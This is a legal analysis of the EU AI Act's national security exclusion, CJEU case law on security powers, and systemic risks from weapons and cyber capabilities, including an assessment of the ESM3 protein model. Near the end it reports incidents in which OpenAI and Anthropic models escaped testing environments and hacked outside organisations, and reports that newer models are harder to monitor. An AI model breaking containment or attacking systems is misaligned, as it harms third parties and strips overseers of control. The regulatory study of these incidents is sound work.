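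### Does the exclusion contradict La Quadrature du Net?

Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion may be unlawful because it covers private companies. She reads *La Quadrature du Net* as deciding that the national security exception applies only to "purely governmental practices", with no private actor involved. The AI Act's exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity, so it "arguably" goes against the Court's case law. She treats that case law as part of EU primary law, which takes precedence over a regulation. Statewatch also thinks the exclusion conflicts with existing law.

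The Court delivered a companion judgment, *Privacy International*, on the same day in October 2020. British ministers had ordered telecoms companies to hand over traffic and location data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The campaign group Privacy International challenged the practice. In both cases the Court held that the ePrivacy Directive applied, because the national rules made private companies process their customers' data.

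The reasoning is in paragraphs 99 to 104 of *La Quadrature du Net*. In paragraph 99, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national measure's security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Under paragraph 103, however, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply when a State restricts the confidentiality of communications directly, without imposing duties on telecoms companies. National law then applies, subject to the EU directive on data processing by the police.

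The Court's ruling is narrower than Vogiatzoglou's summary. The Court distinguished measures that impose data-processing duties on telecoms companies from measures that do not. It did not hold that EU law applies whenever a private company is involved in national security. France imposes no such duty on Mistral by buying its software, so the Court did not address an ordinary contract of this kind.

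Paragraphs 100 and 101 are a bigger problem for her argument. There the Court distinguished its 2006 judgment on air passengers' data. That judgment had placed transfers by airlines outside Directive 95/46, the data protection law of the time, although airlines are private companies too. Directive 95/46 excluded data processing for public security, defence and State security in general terms, "regardless of the person carrying out those operations", whereas the ePrivacy Directive required a distinction based on who was processing the data.

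The AI Act's wording is much closer to that of Directive 95/46, because the Act excludes systems with certain purposes "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". If the Court accepted that one EU law could exclude private companies' security work, another should be able to do the same. The AI Act's exclusion is narrower than the Directive's in one respect, because it does not cover public security purposes.

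Paragraph 99 stops a Member State from escaping an EU law that applies to it, but the EU legislature can still limit what its own laws cover. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, use the same paragraph to argue that the Treaties did not require the Act to exempt national security. Even if they are right, this shows only that the legislators could have chosen a narrower exemption, not that they had to.

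The argument from primary law has a similar weakness. The Court's interpretation of the Treaties or the Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the legislature, but if the Court only decides how far a directive extends, the legislature can write the next law differently. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou answer that the data-retention judgments are rooted in the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection. Those rights strongly influenced what the Court allowed governments to do with the data, but the Court relied mainly on the ePrivacy Directive's own text and structure to decide whether the Directive applied at all.

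For now, the judgment supports the exclusion at least as much as it undermines it, but the Court could still change its mind. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou consider its reasoning in the data-retention cases "far from robust", but they suggest that it could apply EU law just as broadly if the draft ePrivacy exclusion came before it. The Court could also read the AI Act's exclusion narrowly, for example by requiring evidence that a system's purpose really is national security.

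Companies that work for intelligence services are still subject to some EU law, because Article 2(7) of the Act preserves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. If a government orders a telecoms company to keep customer data and then analyses it with an AI system, the exclusion removes the system from the AI Act, but the order still has to meet the conditions in *La Quadrature du Net*. Vogiatzoglou makes this point herself. These laws limit the practical effect of the exclusion for most surveillance of people in the EU, but they do not help with systems that process no personal data, such as software for finding weaknesses in a foreign power grid.

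Paragraph 99 would matter most if a government gave orders to the provider of a public model. For example, a Member State might tell a company to leave a security flaw in its model so that an intelligence service could read what foreign users typed. Because the public also uses the model, its purpose would not be exclusively national security. The flaw would also conflict with the company's duty under Article 55 to keep the model secure. Under *La Quadrature du Net*, the government's security motive would not be enough to set that duty aside. The government would have to rely on the competence clause and argue that enforcing the duty would affect powers that the Treaties reserve to Member States.

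## Can the EU regulate security risks while national security stays with the Member States?

The competence clause in Article 2(3) protects whatever powers the Treaties reserve to the Member States. If protection against terrorism belonged to the Member States alone, the EU could not require a company to stop its model from helping terrorists, however broadly the Act defined systemic risk. The Act's legal basis is also open to doubt, because Article 114 TFEU is a power to regulate the internal market, and preventing a chemical attack does not seem closely related to that purpose. The Court of Justice has heard both objections in a case about firearms.

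### Security in internal-market law

A 1991 directive set minimum common rules on acquiring, owning and moving civilian firearms, so that Member States could stop checking for weapons at their shared borders. The Parliament and the Council tightened it in 2017 in response to terrorist attacks, partly by banning most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles fitted with magazines for more than ten rounds.

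The Czech Republic, with the support of Hungary and Poland, asked the Court to annul the 2017 directive. It argued that the new rules served only public security and had no link with the few real problems in the gun trade. It pointed out that Article 84 TFEU rules out harmonising national laws on crime prevention, and also relied on Article 4(2) TEU. It concluded that the EU had used its power to regulate the internal market to do something the Treaties did not allow.

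The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019). The EU can use Article 114 when differences between national laws obstruct trade or are likely to. If that condition holds, a general interest such as safety may be "a decisive factor in the choices to be made". The EU may also adapt an existing law when circumstances change, and nobody disputed that terrorist threats and cross-border crime had increased since 1991.

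The Court added that safety rules are essential to a market in dangerous goods. A gun endangers the public as well as its owner, and Member States will not readily let guns circulate unless they trust each other's controls. An evaluation of the 1991 rules had found that Member States classified some firearms differently, which hindered legal trade.

The Court answered the argument from Article 4(2) indirectly, by finding that Article 114 was the right legal basis. It did not define where the EU's task ends and national security begins. The directive still let governments authorise banned weapons for purposes such as national defence, provided this was "not contrary to public security or public order".

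Much of this reasoning applies to the AI Act. A powerful model can endanger people who have never used it, and a company could hardly offer one model throughout the Union if each government set its own safety conditions. But part of the judgment concerns the legislature's freedom to update an existing law, and the AI Act was new. The Act must therefore meet the basic condition by itself, which is that conflicting national rules existed or were likely when the legislature adopted it.

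The legislature argued in Recital 3 that some Member States had already explored national rules on AI and that diverging rules could fragment the market. This argument is easier to accept for AI systems in general than for the most capable models, which Member States were probably less close to regulating in 2024. The Court would still be unlikely to strike down the rules on models, because the institutions have "wide discretion" in such complex assessments, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-482/17 Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019). The two-month deadline for bringing a direct action against the Act has also long passed, although a company could still dispute the legal basis when challenging a fine.

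### No general exception for security

A valid EU law would achieve little if a government could set it aside merely by citing security. Italy tried something similar with customs duties, which go largely to the EU budget. From 1999 to 2002 it charged no duties on imported military and dual-use equipment and refused to pay the EU the uncollected amount. It argued that the duties would seriously damage its essential security interests, and that customs procedures could expose information it had promised exporting countries to keep secret.

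In *European Commission v Italian Republic* (2009), the Court of Justice repeated its rule from *Sirdar* that the Treaty contains no general exception for public security. Italy therefore needed a specific exception, and it relied on what is now Article 346 TFEU, which refers to what a State "considers" necessary for its essential security interests.

The Court held that, despite that word, the State does not decide alone. It reads Article 346 strictly, like the free-movement exceptions, and requires the State to prove that it needs to rely on the article. The higher cost of military equipment was not enough to prove this. The Court added that this reasoning applied even more strongly to dual-use equipment, whether or not Italy had imported it exclusively for military purposes.

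The Court was more sympathetic about secrecy, and accepted that a Member State may, "on a case-by-case basis and by way of exception", withhold part or all of a document from the Commission. But it thought Italy's security interests were safe because the officials handling sensitive customs data had a duty of confidentiality and the declarations did not have to be very detailed.

The case concerned the Treaties as they stood before December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty added the sentence that makes national security the sole responsibility of each Member State. Despite this addition, the Court kept to its position in *La Quadrature du Net* and again in *Protectus* (2024), which MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* quotes.

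### Huawei equipment in Estonia

Two recent opinions address what compliance means when a State excludes a company it distrusts. The first concerns Elisa Eesti, one of Estonia's three nationwide mobile operators. Its core network uses Ericsson and Nokia equipment, but the radio network that connects phones to the core uses Huawei equipment. Estonian law requires operators to get permission for the hardware and software in their networks. When Elisa Eesti applied in 2022, the authorities treated Huawei as a high-risk supplier and allowed its equipment only until the end of 2025 in 5G networks and the end of 2029 in older ones.

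The Estonian law has twelve criteria for identifying such suppliers, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*. They include whether the supplier's home country has carried out cyber-attacks on EU Member States and whether it subjects the supplier to state authority without independent judicial control. Elisa Eesti objected that the authorities had not shown whether its equipment posed a risk, how likely the risk was or what damage it could do.

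In her opinion of 19 March 2026, Advocate General Ćapeta considered that EU law applied because the EU's telecoms code itself requires Member States to ensure that networks are secure. In her view, Estonia's permission scheme restricted the freedom to provide a network, but the State could justify it on the grounds in Article 52 TFEU, which include public security. Covington's *CJEU Advocate General Indicates That Communications Network Operators Can Lawfully Be Required* (2026) explains that she regarded the security of communications networks as part of a State's public security. Estonia could therefore defend a national security measure under the Treaty's public security exception, which is further evidence that the same danger can threaten both national and public security.

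Ćapeta also said that the authorities must assess whether the risks associated with a country extend to the manufacturer, and from the manufacturer to the particular hardware and software, taking account of how the operator will use them. Geopolitical concerns alone are not enough. In her view, judges cannot make this assessment themselves, because it requires deep technical, political and security knowledge, but they can insist on a reasonable explanation and use special procedures to examine sensitive evidence. Covington reports that she broadly approved of the level of detail the Estonian rules require.

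Elisa Eesti would not automatically receive compensation, because Ćapeta saw the time limits as a restriction on using its property. Such a restriction requires compensation only if the burden is disproportionately heavy.

She also observed that the security requirements in the telecoms code make EU and national security interests "converge", according to the Court's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). National authorities may therefore draw on risk assessments by EU institutions, even when deciding on their own national security. Estonia had relied on several non-binding EU documents that described some suppliers as posing a materially higher risk.

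This convergence matters for the AI Act because an EU rule that makes a model less useful to terrorists also serves every Member State's national security. But the telecoms code makes Member States responsible for network security, whereas the AI Act puts the Commission in charge of supervising models. Ćapeta's opinion supports the view that the EU can share a security aim with the Member States, but it does not settle who prevails when the EU and a Member State disagree about a particular model.

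### Excluded bidders in Lithuania

The second opinion, by Advocate General Biondi, covers two cases under a Lithuanian law introduced after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the first, a company called Autovici bid to sell and rent out cars. The buyer excluded it because the competent authority said Autovici had links with foreign entities that the authority considered a threat to national security. In the second, another buyer excluded Skinest Baltija from a contract for railway equipment, partly because of two 2018 government decrees that had barred it from earlier contracts.

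Advocate General Biondi proposed that Lithuania could add its own national security grounds for excluding bidders, separate from those in the EU's procurement directives. The directives' rules on exclusion would not apply to these grounds, but general principles of EU law would, including proportionality and the right to challenge a decision in court, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusions de l'avocat général à la Cour Andrea Biondi* (2026).

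A State may also let a security body give opinions that bind other authorities, if the body examines each case individually and gives reasons. The company must be told at least the substance of the decision, but need not be given the classified information behind it. The government can decide how long an exclusion lasts, but only case by case.

No judgment in *Elisa Eesti* had been reported by early December 2026, though Jones Day's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures* had expected one before the end of the year. The judges in the Lithuanian cases began deliberating only in September. Until the Court rules, governments and companies cannot safely rely on either opinion.

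The Estonian case could also influence future legislation. Covington notes that the Commission has proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would allow it to make operators remove components that come from designated high-risk countries. About ten or eleven Member States had adopted concrete measures against high-risk suppliers, with varying results. Under the reasoning in the firearms case, such differences support harmonising the rules, even when every government adopted its own for national security reasons.

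### The Commission's exclusive role

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 162* gives the benefits of centralised expertise as the reason. National market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own tasks. An intelligence service is not normally a market surveillance authority, so the Act gives it no formal way to demand action against a model.

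*Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office without prejudice to "the division of competences between Member States and the Union". This phrase confirms that the word "exclusive" cannot take away a power that the Treaties leave to Member States. It appears in the sentence about the AI Office's role and adds nothing to the Treaties, so it is not a national security exception, though a government might read it as one.

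The Commission's exclusive power also covers only enforcement of the Act's own chapter on models. A national regulator cannot fine a company for a poor risk assessment under Article 55, but the police can still investigate a crime committed with the model, and a ministry can still decide which model its staff may use.

### Withholding information

The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents about its model, and can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough. These requests go to companies, whereas Article 346(1)(a) TFEU protects Member States from having to supply information. A government would have to claim that protection, so a provider cannot refuse a request based on its own view of national security.

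This could happen if a company adapted its public model for an army and the AI Office asked for every test of the model, including tests of the adapted version. National secrecy law would forbid the company to disclose some of the results, but the Commission could fine it for failing to supply them. The government could rely on Article 346(1)(a) TFEU, or on Article 4(2) TEU through the competence clause in the Act.

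Under *Commission v Italy*, the government would have to justify keeping particular documents secret. It could reasonably withhold results that revealed a military plan or a weakness in a weapon. It would find it harder to justify withholding every result merely because the customer was an army, since the same tests might show that the public version was dangerous. A redacted report, or a meeting at which officials inspected the documents without copying them, would often protect the secret and still let the AI Office do its work.

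Article 78 of the AI Act makes total refusal harder to defend because it requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect information classified under EU or national law. The Court relied on a similar duty of confidentiality when it rejected Italy's argument about customs secrecy.

The comparison is limited, because a customs declaration is much less sensitive than a working method for making a nerve agent. A duty of confidentiality also does not provide a secure room, an isolated computer or staff with security clearance. The Act addresses this problem for some high-risk systems that police or immigration authorities develop themselves. Their technical documentation must stay on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right clearance may see it. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models, but the AI Office and a government are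 free to agree on a similar arrangement.

### Banning a model that the Commission allows

A Member State might consider a model too dangerous even though the Commission has not acted against it. The State's legal power to act would depend on what it banned.

A Member State has most freedom over its own use of a model. A government that keeps a model off its diplomats' computers is choosing its tools, and the AI Act does not oblige anyone to buy a model. If the government excludes a supplier from a public contract, Biondi's conditions would apply. If it forbids private operators to use the model in power stations or phone networks, the closest comparison is *Elisa Eesti*, and it would need an assessment of what the model does there and how it could cause harm. In that assessment, a model that drafts letters for an electricity company is quite different from one that helps to control the grid.

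A ban on offering the model to the public would be much harder to defend. According to recital 1, the Act prevents Member States from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. The recital mentions systems rather than models, but a national ban would normally target the chatbot, which is a system. Article 114 TFEU would be of little help to the State. Once the EU has harmonised a subject, paragraph 5 allows new national rules only to protect the environment or the working environment, not public security.

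The State could still invoke Article 4(2) TEU. Its case would be weakest if it only disagreed with the Commission about the risk that the model would help someone make a weapon, because it would be repeating, in the name of national security, an assessment that the Act gives to the Commission. Its case would be stronger if it had evidence of a specific threat at home, such as a group already using the model to prepare an attack on a particular target. Preventing that attack is plainly a national security task, and temporarily blocking the service in that country might be proportionate if arresting the suspects or closing their accounts would not be enough.

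*Campus Oil* supports this distinction, because EU rules there left a gap that Ireland could fill. A government could similarly argue that the Commission's general supervision does not protect it from a particular plot. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 offers a more ordinary route when a provider is based in another Member State. It lets a State restrict a given online service for reasons of public security, "including the safeguarding of national security and defence". The State normally has to notify the Commission and ask the provider's home country to act first, but it can skip these steps in an urgent case.

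### Keeping a model that the Commission restricts

The opposite conflict arises if the Commission orders a provider to restrict its model or take it off the market, and a government wants to keep using it. The order is addressed to the provider. If a defence ministry already runs a copy on its own computers exclusively for military work, the exclusion in Article 2(3) covers the use of that system, and the Commission's order cannot easily stop that use.

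The ministry is more exposed if it uses the model through the provider's servers or depends on the provider for updates. It could ask for an exemption, and there would be good reasons to grant one. Supplying a single ministry over a closed network poses little danger to the public, so an order that also ended this service might go further than necessary. The competence clause would support the request if losing the model would interrupt real national security work.

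Article 346(1)(b) TFEU would probably help less. It covers measures connected with the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material", and such measures must not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. A model trained to guide missiles might qualify, but a general model that officers use for planning and paperwork probably would not. The Court's treatment of dual-use equipment in *Commission v Italy* supports this conclusion.

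A government could not rely on its own need for the model to keep the public version on sale. The ministry's security does not depend on public access, unless the provider would go out of business without its civilian customers. Even then, the government would have to show, as in *Campus Oil*, that its aim was more than economic.

If the two sides could not agree, the government could ask the EU courts to annul the Commission's decision, and the Commission could sue a government that obstructed it. Ordinary proceedings can be slow. The Commission first issued a formal opinion against Italy over customs duties in July 1985, and after long interruptions the Court gave judgment in December 2009. Article 348 TFEU lets the Commission or another Member State go straight to the Court when a State makes improper use of its powers under Article 346. The Court then rules in closed session.

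### Testing for weapons risks without the secrets

The hardest practical problem is that the AI Office may lack the knowledge it needs. To test whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, testers have to know which answers are right and which a terrorist could not easily find elsewhere. Some of the best evidence is in published science, but details of past weapons programmes and likely attack methods may be classified in the few Member States that have them. The Code of Practice expects providers to assess CBRN risks, but most of their staff have no access to such information either.

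The AI Act does not oblige a government to hand over its weapons knowledge. Member States have a general duty under the Treaties to help the Commission with its tasks, and the Court cited that duty against Italy. But a State that withheld instructions for making a nerve agent would have a strong defence under Article 346(1)(a) TFEU. Article 78 of the Act protects the confidentiality of information the Commission already has, but does not create a right to obtain it.

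A national laboratory could instead run the tests. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the Commission has adopted an implementing regulation under that Article. Experts with clearance could question the model in a secure facility and report only whether it gave dangerous help, keeping the questions and correct answers secret. The Commission would get a usable result, but it would have to trust the laboratory, and other Member States might suspect the laboratory's home country of being lenient with a company based there.

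The provider would also want to know why its model had failed. In several immigration cases, the Court has held that people whom a State treats as a security risk must be told at least the "essence of the grounds". The first was *ZZ* (2013), and Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, traces the rule through later Hungarian cases. In *GM* (2022), the Court held that a judge's access to the secret file cannot make up for the affected person's inability to answer the allegations, and that unexplained opinions from security agencies cannot bind the asylum authority.

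Those judgments protected individuals who risked losing a residence permit or asylum, so a court might accept a shorter explanation for a company. But companies also have the right to an effective remedy, and a provider cannot fix a fault it doesn't know about. The AI Office could perhaps tell the provider that the model had corrected a critical mistake in making a certain class of toxic agent, without naming the agent or the step. If even that revealed too much, the Commission might have to find unclassified evidence for the same conclusion.

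Hungary's experience suggests that some security agencies would rather drop a case than disclose their reasons. According to Matevžič, after *GM* the agencies in several cases issued new opinions finding that the person was no longer a risk, instead of disclosing the grounds for their earlier view. An agency that knew a model was dangerous could likewise keep its evidence secret while protecting its own government's networks, leaving the AI Office to judge the model on public evidence alone.

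## Are weapons and cyber-attack capabilities risks to public security under the Act?

Article 3(65) lists the interests that a systemic risk can harm, but it does not name specific dangers such as weapons or cyber-attacks. Recital 110 and the Code of Practice both treat these as systemic risks. Both can endanger public security, but the term "public security" matters more for cyber-attacks, because they can severely disrupt a State or steal from it without injuring anyone.

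### Weapons and hacking in recital 110

The recital, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes in full, first sorts harms into groups, putting public security with democratic processes and economic security. It later lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified but does not group them, so it is unclear whether the legislators thought of a biological weapon as a matter of health, safety or public security.

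On risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials, the passage refers to the ways in which "barriers to entry can be lowered", including for developing, acquiring or using weapons. The concern is more that additional people will be able to make existing weapons than that a model will invent a new one. A small group without experience faces many more of these barriers than an army laboratory, which has few left.

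The passage lists offensive cyber capabilities, including the discovery, exploitation and operational use of vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder in). It also lists models that interfere with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. It covers failures of human control as well as deliberate misuse, so a risk need not involve a human attacker.

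A recital cannot create a duty, but it may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule, according to a Court of Justice ruling cited in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). In Recital 110, the legislators used weapons development to illustrate the risks they were regulating. That choice would be hard to explain if keeping weapons from terrorists were purely a national security task and therefore outside the interests in Article 3(65).

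### The two lists in the Code of Practice

Providers that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter commit to a written framework for keeping systemic risks "acceptable" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, they apply the framework at each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run.

Signatories use two lists to identify risks. Appendix 1.1 repeats the five interests in Article 3(65), with public security as a separate item. Each provider has to use it to consider what its own model could do to each interest. The examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes.

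Appendix 1.4 specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN, meaning help with attacks or accidents that involve such weapons or materials
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups of people or of important decision-makers

A signatory therefore does not have to decide which interest a biological weapon would harm, because it must assess that risk anyway. The term "public security" matters more in Appendix 1.1, for dangers to the State that fit none of the four specified risks. For example, a model might forge court orders and land titles so well that public registries could no longer rely on their own files.

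According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission's July 2025 press release on the Code cited lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons as an example of risks to "fundamental rights and safety". The passage it quotes does not mention public security. This wording suggests that officials thought first of the people such weapons would injure, though a press release is weak evidence of what a law means.

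Signatories to the Code accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk (European Commission, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must comply with Article 55 in some other way and work out from the definition of systemic risk which risks count.

### What public security adds to health and safety

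A biological attack on a large city would harm public health and safety, and under *Tsakouridis* it would also be a matter of public security, because it would endanger a large part of the population. Less extreme cases can affect some of these interests but not others.

| What the model helps someone do | Public health and safety | Public security |
|---|---|---|
| Release a pathogen in a city | Clearly affected | Clearly affected |
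| Contaminate a government district with radioactive material, injuring few people | Affected on a small scale | Clearly affected, because institutions have to close |
| Shut down a power grid | Affected once hospitals or heating fail | Clearly affected from the start |
| Copy a defence ministry's secret files | Not obviously affected | Affected, as a risk to military interests |
| Make weapons for a war outside the EU | Affected mainly outside the EU | Affected if the war seriously disturbs foreign relations or peace between nations |

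The last row relies on the export cases of the 1990s, in which the Court accepted that a danger abroad can threaten a Member State's own security. Without the words "public security", a provider could argue that injuries on another continent are not a risk "at Union level".

Cyber-attacks show the difference between safety and public security. The Act does not define "safety", but its definition of a "safety component" refers to the "health and safety of persons or property". On that reading, malware that wrecks the machines in an empty factory could count as harm to safety. An intruder who only reads files damages neither people nor property, but the theft can still affect public security if the files belong to a defence ministry. Stealing a shoe shop's files is a crime but does not affect public security.

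The distinction between safety and public security should influence what providers measure. A test designed only around safety would estimate how many people an attack could injure. To cover public security, a provider would also assess how long a court system or tax office might be out of action, and whether anyone would notice an intruder in a ministry's network.

### A biological weapon, element by element

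A fictional company, Halden, plans to offer a language model through its own app and to sell access to other developers. Before release, it runs a trial in which biology graduates plan how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Those who use the model get much further than those who have only a search engine and last year's models. Halden knows of no one who wants to actually produce such a pathogen.

Halden's model is clearly general-purpose, because it writes, translates, programs and answers questions on almost any subject. Article 3(65) also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The trial helps to test this condition because it compares the model with older tools. If both groups of graduates had done equally well, the danger would have existed without the model.

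Hacker and colleagues criticise this condition because they see no clear reason why a harm should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. Biological weapons are an example. In three years, Halden's model may no longer match the capabilities of the best models, but the pathogen would be just as deadly. Halden would probably keep its duties even then, because the presumption based on computing power does not lapse as a model gets older. It could still argue that the particular risk no longer met the definition.

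The definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market. A large outbreak would have such an impact. In 2020, Member States closed borders and restricted exports of medical masks because of COVID-19. Even a small attack can disrupt trade. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and forced postal centres to close.

The grammar of Article 3(65) leaves it unclear whether market impact is a separate requirement, which matters for attacks with less effect on trade. *Recital 111* gives some support to the looser reading, under which it is not a separate requirement, because it treats high-impact capabilities and a significant impact on the internal market through reach as alternatives. However, the recital concerns the classification of models rather than individual risks.

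The harm must be actual or "reasonably foreseeable". Halden's trial makes it foreseeable even though nobody is known to be planning an attack. Even a small chance of an epidemic counts, given how severe one would be. Halden could not have avoided the issue by skipping the trial, since Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model. The word "reasonably" also suggests that harm counts if a careful provider would have foreseen it. Recital 111 recognises that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, so Halden has to keep looking for dangerous capabilities after that point.

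The risk from a weapon seems to meet the last condition, that it "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", because every developer who builds on Halden's model gets its knowledge of pathogens, and a safeguard that works in Halden's own app may fail in another developer's product. The condition still seems an odd fit, since a pathogen spreads through people and a small group needs only one account to use the model. The risk would spread further if Halden published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone could then copy the model and try to remove its safeguards. Recital 110 lists release strategies and the removal of guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk.

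The danger therefore meets every condition, and the group's small size makes no difference because the definition depends on the harm. Halden may not have to withhold the model. It could train the model to refuse such requests, monitor how people use it, or allow only laboratories it has checked to use the most dangerous biological functions.

### A protein model that may fall outside the Act

The result can be quite different for a model trained only on biological data. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the provider of ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, should have the duties in Article 55. They conclude that under the current rules the provider probably does not have them.

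ESM3 works with a protein's sequence of building blocks, its three-dimensional structure and its function. A user enters what is known, such as part of a sequence or keywords about the desired function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can test thousands of variants this way in a fraction of the time laboratory work would take. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), is free to download for research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's interface, which has safety filters.

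Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They think ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They describe these judgements as subjective and did not measure the effect in experiments.

Other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can make an attack more likely without helping with every step. For example, if the seven steps are independent, doubling the chance of success at four of them would make completing all seven sixteen times as likely, because the chances multiply. But this does not show that ESM3 doubles the chance of success at any step, and an attacker without materials or a laboratory would still fail.

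Article 3(65) covers only risks from general-purpose AI models. If ESM3 is not one, its dangers are not systemic risks under the Act, however many people they threaten and however broadly the Court interprets "public security".

There are reasonable arguments for treating ESM3 as general-purpose:

- It performs many different tasks within protein science, and other software can build on its results.
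- Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained in a certain way on large amounts of data, as displaying significant generality.
- Annex XIII, which sets out criteria for classifying a model as having systemic risk, gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Their indicative test requires that a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the guidelines, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and nothing else gives a model so wide a range of capabilities. They exclude models made only for playing chess or for modelling weather or physical systems. ESM3 produces protein sequences and structures, so it does not appear to generate language in this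 sense.

Qureshi and colleagues think that even the smallest version passes the computing part of the test, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but that figure looks too high. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (small units of data). With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the result is about 6.5 × 10^21, well below the threshold. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download and which worries them most, fails both parts of the test.

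The argument from Annex XIII is also weaker than it looks. The annex helps the Commission decide which general-purpose models have systemic risk, so its reference to biological sequences may refer to a broad model that can also handle them. Such a model would be covered if it met the other conditions. A chatbot that could design proteins would therefore be in a different legal position from a specialised model that designed them better.

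The guidelines do not bind the Court, and they allow for case-by-case assessment. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably revising the guidelines soon afterwards. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. That amendment would not be enough on its own, because the definition of systemic risk is also limited to general-purpose models.

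They also suggest letting authorities control exports of biological models by adding them to the EU's list of dual-use items, which does not currently include them. They acknowledge that this would not stop an attacker who was already in the EU.

### The first enforcement test

The first serious test of the Commission's powers over model providers concerns hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In both cases the models had escaped from testing environments, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

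These incidents combined two of the Code's specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence. The break-in at a platform for developers probably did not threaten public security by itself, because no essential service stopped and no large part of the population was in danger. But a provider has to assess what its model could do next, and a model that can break into one company's systems might also break into a hospital's or a ministry's.

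The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models about their cybersecurity and safety practices (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The questions included how much access the companies gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored the use of models after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request before it imposes a fine.

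Virkkunen did not name the companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic was whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

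According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urged EU leaders to make full use of the Act's powers, including fines and removal from the market. They were concerned that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

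By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation into either company. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to do so, perhaps in December or January. According to The Next Web, a Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

### Does the research exclusion cover escaped models?

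Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models both made and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service.

Article 2(6) is harder for an AI company to use. Pistillo notes that recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He thinks a model that a company builds to study how deception arises in AI could qualify, but not one that helps it develop its next commercial product. He draws on the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which makes a similar distinction and defines scientific research partly by small quantities and "controlled conditions".

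The comparison is imperfect. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as with the particle accelerator at CERN, and that the GDPR describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. But if controlled conditions are part of the test, a model that has broken into another organisation's computers no longer meets it, whatever its developers intended.

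Article 2(8) fits the incidents better because it expressly covers testing. However, its exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the text in force since July 2026. It would be difficult to argue that a test becomes a real-world test once a model reaches the internet, because the definition describes temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather reliable data. A company whose model escaped from a simulated environment was not trying to run that kind of test.

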